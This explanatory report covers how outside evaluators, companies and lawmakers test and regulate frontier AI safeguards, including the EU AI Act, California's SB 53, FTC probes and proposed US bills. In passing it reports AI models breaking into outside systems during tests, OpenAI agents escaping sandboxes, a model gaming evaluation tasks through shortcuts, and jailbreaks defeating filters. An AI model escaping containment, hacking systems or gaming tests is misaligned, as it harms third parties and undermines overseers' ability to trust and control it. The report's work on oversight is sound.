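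OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) says evaluators should report which claim they tested, which safeguards were on, how they tried to elicit the behaviour, how many attempts they made, and how much time and money they spent. It allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. OpenAI's own summary of the four firms' attacks on Astra, published three months later, was thin by this standard because it left out how many hours the firms spent.

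OpenAI also asks evaluators to check their own results for errors, which even independent evaluators can make. Its example is METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

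Assessors also need specific claims to assess. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports outside verification but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims that can be cleanly confirmed or refuted. Cotra is writing about loss of control, where the science is least developed. The objection is weaker for misuse filters, for which a company could already set a target measured in hours.

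### From "employee-like access" to a pilot

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Brundage and colleagues had asked for rules on all of these.

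Critics soon compared the pilot with what had been promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

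OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the partners are credible and the work valuable, but that the pilot still falls short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. The restriction on conversations may be the most serious limitation, because people often know about faults that no test or document would reveal. In the biology example, an attacker could not have learned that nobody read the alert queue, but any member of the monitoring team could quickly have told an assessor.

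Giving an outside assessor access can help a developer find problems before the assessor does. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR when they noticed a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic might not have found without METR's involvement. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

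The same incidents also show that using outside evaluators brings risks. All four happened in tests built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners, and a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet when it was supposed to be in a simulation.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August Risk Report argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The report's main argument ended with a review by Claude. METR's review, published on 20 October, provided a check by people outside the company.

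METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

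METR's agreement with Anthropic rested on the limited capabilities of July's models, so it did not validate any safeguard. For the same reason, it does not automatically extend to the more capable models Anthropic released in November.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. In the Forum's terms it was a holistic review, which checks the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. The Forum warns that documents describe how a developer intended its systems to work, which may differ from how they run. It also warns that reviewers who do no hands-on testing are worse than red teams at finding new attacks. METR could see that Anthropic's argument was weak, but it could not tell how often a misaligned model would have got past the monitoring.

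The veto in METR's terms is hard to reconcile with the spirit of Anthropic's promise to let outside reviewers of a Risk Report publish anything not confidential, though the promise may apply only to reviews the policy requires. METR says it agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for evaluators, and it expects different terms in future.

In November METR reported on the automated research section, this time with far more internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement could matter even though both sides rated the risk as low, because crossing a threshold can oblige a company to do more.

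Earlier reviews led to documented revisions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, received a revised version on 3 March, and reviewed that too. In May METR did the same with a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Both times it published the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public text. This is a good model for recording what follows a finding. However, the revisions were to Anthropic's written arguments, and improving those does not necessarily improve the safeguards.

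### Whether evaluators are independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and it is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

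In the October review, METR criticised Anthropic severely even though Anthropic held a veto, which is some evidence against the charge that METR goes easy on the company. One review is not conclusive, and social ties may affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask more than what it is willing to write. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR could do little in response except disclose that its access had ended.

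*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The two complaints suggest opposite biases, one towards the companies and the other presumably towards alarm. Both are easier to assess if evaluators publish their methods and evidence, because readers can then check the reasoning without trusting the evaluators. The small number of qualified evaluators makes the problem worse, since many of the people who understand these systems well enough to test them have worked for, studied with or lived near the people who build them.

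### What companies do with the findings

A finding reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of such action in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

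They then kept only findings that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. That left 211, of which 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

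Most of that result depends on what counts as a response. The company must have publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The measure must also be proportionate to the risk. Suppose an outside laboratory reports that it got past the invented biology filter. The rules would probably work like this:

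| What the company does | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Retrains the filter and tells nobody | No |
| Announces that it has "strengthened its biology safeguards" | No, because the claim is not specific |
| Announces a retrained filter without mentioning the laboratory's finding | No, because nothing links the two |
| Announces a retrained filter and credits the finding | Yes, if the change is proportionate |
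| Does the same, but the new filter is no better | Probably yes |

The study's main limit is that companies can fix problems without announcing the fix or crediting anyone, sometimes for good reasons. An announcement may point attackers to a weakness that still exists in other products, and a single update may address a dozen reports at once. The 86% is therefore not the share of findings that companies ignored. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, and the study's figure would still be 86%.

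Two other features of the count could make companies look worse than they are. Findings from August 2026 had been public for less than four months when the study came out. Some findings may also need no new measure, for instance if an evaluator shows that a model has a dangerous ability that the developer's existing safeguards already address. However, the study counts a fix once a company announces it, whether or not anyone has confirmed that it works, so the number of verified repairs could be well below 25.

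The study is much stronger evidence about what outsiders can know than about what companies did with the 154 findings. A customer or regulator relying on public records could not connect a particular repair to a particular fault. The study concludes, with suitable caution, that there is little public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that others can attribute and verify. Even the well-documented joint exercises with AISI and CAISI produced no published outside retest of a particular fix.

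Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had acted on only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those actions was binding.

### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies might respond more consistently if there were formal mechanisms, like those in the other sectors, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

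| Mechanism | Current practice in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Access | Developers usually grant it voluntarily and set the terms |
| Response | Public and specific for 25 of the 179 significant findings |
| Remediation | The developer decides what to fix and when; OpenAI released GPT-5 while still patching a jailbreak that beat every layer |
| Verification | Occasional; SecureBio retested a repaired model for OpenAI, but AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 |
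| Follow-up | Occasional; METR reviewed two Anthropic reports again after revisions |

AI developers have done each of these things at least once, so none of them is impractical. But nothing ensures that they will do them again, particularly when a finding is embarrassing or a release date is close. Under TIBER-EU, by contrast, a bank that has finished the secret phase of its test must go on to the joint exercise even if the results were bad.

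The comparison with older industries has limits. A food inspector can measure bacteria against an agreed standard, but people still disagree about how to measure a jailbreak. AI products also change much faster than most medicines or aircraft, so a model could be out of use before a slow formal process verifies its repair. These are reasons to keep the procedure short, but a company can still acknowledge a finding, say whether it has acted, and let the person who found the fault test for it again.

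## What current law requires companies to show

The law now requires some companies to document and test their safeguards, though companies still mostly decide for themselves how to respond when an outsider finds a fault. The EU's AI Act covers providers of the most capable models on the European market, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with it. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The US federal government has an executive order on advanced AI and a much older law against deceiving consumers.

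A law could require a company to list its safeguards, test them, prove that they meet a target, or let others check them.

| | List safeguards | Test them | Prove they meet a target | Let others check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the regulator | Yes, by adversarial testing of the model | No fixed target | Yes, the regulator |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for the regulator | Yes, including under attack | Only the company's own criteria for acceptable risk | Yes, outside evaluators in most cases |
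| California's SB 53 | Yes, in public | As its own framework promises | Only if its framework sets one | No, but it must describe how it uses outsiders |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | No | Only if it volunteers |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | No | Enough to support its claims | Only a target it advertises | The Commission can demand documents |

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

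Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The article doesn't specify how well a safeguard has to work.

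The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or retraining. If a company relies on its safeguards to judge a risk acceptable, an appendix requires it to test whether they work as planned and how far attackers could get round them or switch them off. A company that only ran a fixed list of prompts through its filter would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

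The Code still lets the company set the standard it must meet. Under Measure 4.1, the company defines measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what the model can do, and includes a safety margin in case safeguards fail. It may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. The Code does not specify, for example, whether a "sufficiently robust" filter must withstand 20 hours of skilled attack or 200.

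Outside evaluation was disputed during drafting, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the final Code made it mandatory in most cases despite talk of dropping the requirement. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the two exemptions in Appendix 3.5. A company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption makes sense for minor updates. The second could become important because so few organisations do this work, but a company using it has to search early and account for the extra uncertainty.

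Once a model is on the market, the company must also give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This access would let them measure how much of the model's ability a jailbreak restores. OpenAI's account of the new jailbreaks it found in Astra does not include this figure.

The company must put all this evidence into a Model Report and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report covers:

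- why the company considers the risks acceptable, with its safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold
- each safeguard, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations
- the risk with safeguards in place compared with the model's full abilities
- any reports by outside evaluators, or the reason there are none

The company normally sends the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model. It has to update the report if it has reason to think its argument no longer holds, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models. In the biology filter example, a more capable replacement model would therefore require new evidence. The public gets at most a summary, so the AI Office may have much better evidence about safeguards than readers of system cards do.

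The Code is voluntary. Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories on the Commission's list, which AI for Less Suffering reproduces in part. Anthropic and Amazon have also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused in July 2025 to sign any part of the Code. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does.

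### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from providers. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Providers must then give access to the model through an API or by other technical means. The Commission can also require better safeguards, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies.

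The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they monitor use after release, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The Belfer Center found that companies seldom document a response to such recommendations.

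If a company ignores a first request, the Commission has to send a second, stronger demand, and can fine the company only if it fails to answer that one too. The Commission can also fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers, so making a false statement to the AI Office carries more legal risk than leaving information out of a system card.

Asked about OpenAI's agents in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. This is the Commission's strongest power, but its only known enforcement by early December consisted of requests for information. It had not announced a fine or ordered a company to change a safeguard.

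Two of those requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because it excludes research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal tests that involved an unreleased model, but the tests also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the exclusion covers such tests, the AI Office will have much more power over the filters that customers face than over the isolation of research systems.

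### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law would not cover a developer that reached the same capabilities with less computing.

A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before release, and uses third parties to assess how well they work. The law requires a company to describe its approach to third-party assessment, but not to commission one. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

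When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders took part. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. A report could satisfy these rules and still omit how many hours a red team worked or whether the team could adapt its attacks.

A "catastrophic risk" must involve an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve one of several dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. A filter that fails only against less serious crime is therefore outside the law's main concern.

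SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could violate this rule by announcing that a safeguard was live when it was still a prototype. A company that honestly overestimated how well its filter worked after a weak test would have a good defence.

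Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of evidence about problems such as alerts that nobody reads.

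The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is more favourable in *Trust but Verify* (2026). It describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The bargain is meant to produce evidence for later policy without imposing rules that may soon be obsolete. Carnegie identifies three early choices for the state: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

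ARI and Carnegie seem to disagree less than their titles suggest. SB 53 gives the state documents to check and a power to sue, but unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not give officials a routine right to test a model. The verification that "trust but verify" calls for is still mostly missing. Several people involved in the Carnegie report have since moved to institutions with a stake in the outcome. One of the writers now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and one adviser works at OpenAI.

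### What would count as breaking a framework

A company clearly violates its framework if it promises an outside red team before every release and then releases a model without one, but not if the framework says only that the company "may" use outsiders. Courts have yet to settle several questions about the cases in between.

One open question is whether a failed safeguard itself violates SB 53. Suppose a company promises in its framework that filters will make it "highly unlikely" that attackers get dangerous help, and a researcher then gets such help in 30 hours. The attorney general could argue that the company had promised a result and failed to deliver it. The company could reply that it had promised only to assess its safeguards, had done so, and had reached a reasonable conclusion that turned out to be wrong. Under the company's reading, SB 53 would place few requirements on how well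 safeguards work.

It is also unclear how violations would be counted. If a company leaves a promised filter off in an API and a coding assistant for 100 days, that might be one violation, two (one per product) or 200 (one per product per day), so the maximum penalty could be anywhere from $1 million to $200 million. A $1 million penalty would be a minor expense for a company with revenue of several billion dollars.

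The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since vague commitments are hard to enforce. Requiring companies to explain changes makes it more visible when they weaken their commitments but doesn't forbid them from doing so. The EU's Code has less of this problem because signatories must meet its requirements whatever they promise in their frameworks.

### The Hugging Face attack as a first test

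The attack on Hugging Face showed how narrow SB 53's incident-reporting rule is. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. The rule covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but the state concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

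Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the attack that the law was strong. By September, according to Pho, Wiener thought Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed the earlier, broader bill.

California instead used older laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming to monitor its models and test them in secure sandboxes, broke its own internal policies, and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

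The state has yet to prove these claims, which concern the difference between a declared safeguard and a working one. If it wins, companies would have a strong reason to test safeguards before describing them to the public, even where SB 53 doesn't require testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

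The case also shows how hard it can be to get the evidence. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. The state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In the EU, by contrast, a company can be fined for refusing a formal demand for information before anyone has proved that a safeguard was weak.

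Private groups have also used the unfair competition law, since they cannot sue under SB 53. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Outside California, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over what his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

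### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have used that standard to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. In negotiations with the governor, lawmakers replaced the standard with duties much closer to California's, which require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

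New York is stricter than California in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can cost them up to $3 million. The state is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. A permanent office could develop the expertise to notice weak tests in transparency reports, though its usefulness will depend on its staff and on what companies must tell it.

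Illinois has enacted a law on the same three subjects of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair reason not to require a particular filter by law, but a weaker reason not to require reports on how a filter was tested.

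### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

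Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government can help choose those partners, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can strengthen their defences first. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or approval before release.

The order addresses what models can do and does not require safeguards to be tested. Government testers with 30 days' access might attack a company's filters anyway, but the company would not have to fix any weaknesses they found. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with dangerous biological knowledge and no useful filter would not be covered unless it could also hack. A separate section requires the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers,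 so the legal pressure falls on attackers rather than on developers whose safeguards fail.

### The Federal Trade Commission and claims about safety

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under long-standing Commission policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that advertises a filter as stopping 99% of attacks therefore needs a test that supports the figure. This is the closest federal law comes to requiring validation, but a company can avoid the requirement by not giving a figure.

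The claim can be implicit. In a proposed policy statement on AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons, the FTC refers to both explicit and implicit claims about how effective and suitable an AI system is. The proposal is not about safeguards, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that calls a product safe for schools without testing it under attack.

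Axios reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil demand for documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers records of security incidents, safeguarding practices, privacy policies and marketing materials. Investigators could compare the marketing with the internal records to find out whether a company knew that a safeguard was weaker than it claimed.

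The agency also planned to question executives and send demands to third-party AI organisations. If those organisations include evaluators, investigators could obtain findings that developers have kept out of published reports.

The FTC's remedies are slow. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order that restricts the company's conduct, often for many years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. An order could require regular outside assessments, as FTC orders on data security often do. The agency also has to show that the claim mattered to consumers, which is harder for a technical framework that few customers read than for an advertisement.

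### One failed filter under each law

Suppose a large company lists a biology filter in its framework, turns it on in every product, and advertises "robust protection against weapons misuse". Before release, the company tested the filter only on a fixed list of 1,000 dangerous prompts, and it blocked 980. A month after release, an independent researcher spends 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak and publishes the result without the method, but nobody has been hurt.

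| Law | Would officials have noticed before the researcher published? | What could they do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if the company signed the Code | Probably, if they read the Model Report closely | Demand records, test the model, require a better filter, restrict sales or impose a fine |
| EU, if it did not sign | Only if they had asked for its test records | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | Sue if the company broke its framework or misled the public |
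| Executive Order 14409 | No | Nothing under the order |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | No | Investigate the advertisement and seek an order |

In the EU, the Model Report should show that the company never tested the filter against an adaptive attacker, and an outside evaluator might have found the jailbreak first. The AI Office would still have to decide that 30 hours was too short for the filter to count as "sufficiently robust". The company could answer that the jailbreak took expertise and that its monitoring would have caught an ordinary user. To settle this, the AI Office could appoint experts to attack the live service with monitoring and bans switched on.

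California's attorney general would start with what the company promised in its framework. If the framework promised "appropriate testing", 1,000 prompts might be enough, and the state would probably have to base its case on the claim of "robust protection". If it promised adaptive red-teaming by outsiders, the company would have broken that promise even if the filter had worked perfectly. New York could bring much the same case from January.

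The FTC's case would depend heavily on what the company knew. "Robust" is vague, and the company could point to its 98% score as a reasonable basis for the word. But if its own red team had found the same jailbreak before release, the advertisement would be much harder to defend. The FTC could use an investigative demand to obtain a record like the red team's report. The same report would weaken a good-faith defence in California.

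If it had been a cyber filter, the company could have volunteered the model for government testing under the executive order. Testers might have confirmed that the model was dangerous without trying to bypass the filter. Even if they had bypassed it, the company could have released the model on schedule.

Suppose someone uses the jailbreak to make a toxin that kills three people. A signatory of the EU's Code would have to report the deaths as a serious incident if the model had contributed to them. In California, the company might not have to report anything, because harm from misuse must be catastrophic to require a report, and three deaths are far below the threshold of 50.

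## How regulators could require proof that a safeguard works

No AI law now in force specifies what level of attack a safeguard must withstand. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and airports have long tested protections directly by having people attack them. Technology companies also pay accountants to check that their security controls work throughout the year, usually because customers insist on it.

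### Tests in other industries

| | Who tests | How often | What counts as passing | What outsiders learn | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large EU banks | Hired attackers, under a public authority | Every three years by default | No pass mark | Almost nothing about individual banks | The bank gives the authority a repair plan |
| US nuclear plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with a mock attack team | At least every three years | Guards stop the team before it destroys enough equipment to damage the reactor core | National totals | The plant fixes the weakness, or compensates for it, before inspectors leave |
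| US airport screening | Undercover government testers | No published schedule | Screeners find the hidden item | Little, apart from leaks | Retraining and new procedures |
| SOC 2 audits of technology companies | An accounting firm the company hires | Usually every year | The auditor's opinion that controls met set criteria | Customers see the report in confidence | Customers may go elsewhere |

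The bank tests come under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law behind the TIBER-EU exercises on live systems. The most significant banks must use outside testers to attack their systems. The authority then issues an attestation that the bank ran the test properly, which a bank can still get if its defenders missed every attack. Because a bank cannot fail the test for weak defenses, it has less reason to want an easy one. This makes the tests good for finding weaknesses, but the same approach applied to AI would not keep a model with a weak filter off the market.

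To pass the nuclear exercises, guards must be able to defeat attackers specified by the Commission, which sets their weapons and training and keeps the details secret. A plant therefore can't choose a weak opponent, whereas AISI's procedure for AI safeguards lets developers describe their own attacker. In the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants they tested, even though the plants had months of warning. The programme later had a conflict of interest, when the mock attackers came from Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded many of the plants.

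Airport screening shows what can happen when testers find faults and nobody has a deadline to fix them. In 2015, according to leaked results, undercover testers got fake weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government reassigned the acting head of the screening agency and ordered retraining. But in 2019 Congress's audit office found that the agency had formally resolved none of the nine vulnerabilities from covert tests that it had put through a new tracking process. The agency had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work on some of them.

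SOC 2 audits examine whether staff and systems do their jobs on ordinary days, which a short attack cannot test. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks whether controls are well designed on a single date. For Type 2, the auditor also samples records from a period, usually three to twelve months, to see whether the controls operated. In the biology filter example, alerts went to a queue that nobody read. A Type 1 auditor might have found a sensible written rule that staff must review alerts within a day. A Type 2 auditor would have picked some alerts and asked who reviewed them. Neither auditor would have attacked the filter, so an AI regulator would need evidence from both audits and attacks.

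### What lawmakers have proposed for AI

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, so some details below may have changed. Its strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed private assessor, who would see unredacted records, interview staff, and report at least every six months on whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate.

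Fixed deadlines would follow each report:

1. Within 14 days, the company tells the assessor in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections.
2. Within another seven days, the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the opinion to the regulator and publishes the report with redactions.

A company that missed its deadlines could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. Every recommendation would get a written answer, which would fill much of the gap that the Belfer Center found.

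The bill is weaker on what counts as an adequate safeguard. Under the July text, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who expected the model to speed up the search for new medicines could accept a filter that a specialist beats in ten hours, while another assessor could reject it. The assessment provisions also don't require anyone to test the safeguards by attacking them. Regulators would later write the minimum requirements for assessments and the rules on when a repair is compulsory.

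The bill does give assessors a reason to be thorough, since an assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This might offset some of the influence a company has over an assessor it pays, but it might also lead assessors to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves. Much would depend on the regulator, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

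By early December, Congress had two more proposals besides Trahan's revised bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Trahan's version has no binding federal standards. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The White House is moving faster on outside audits, and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire safety auditors.

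*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, is modelled on nuclear and biological safety. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners based inside the companies would then test whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. The hazard scale alone would list safeguards without showing that they work, as the tables in companies' frameworks do. The examiners are the more valuable part, but the proposal sets no standard that a safeguard must meet to pass their tests.

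There is precedent for resident examiners. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites existing laws providing for on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking, meat production and other industries. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that periodic inspections and standard reports can't keep up with such a fast-moving industry, and that regulators need people who get to know one company well.

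Other proposals concern who should do the checking. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres are allowed to do little outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. The proposal is for measuring what models can do, but the centres could also test safeguards.

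Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers pay for FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. Lawfare traces the recent idea to an April proposal for a federally supervised body of this kind.

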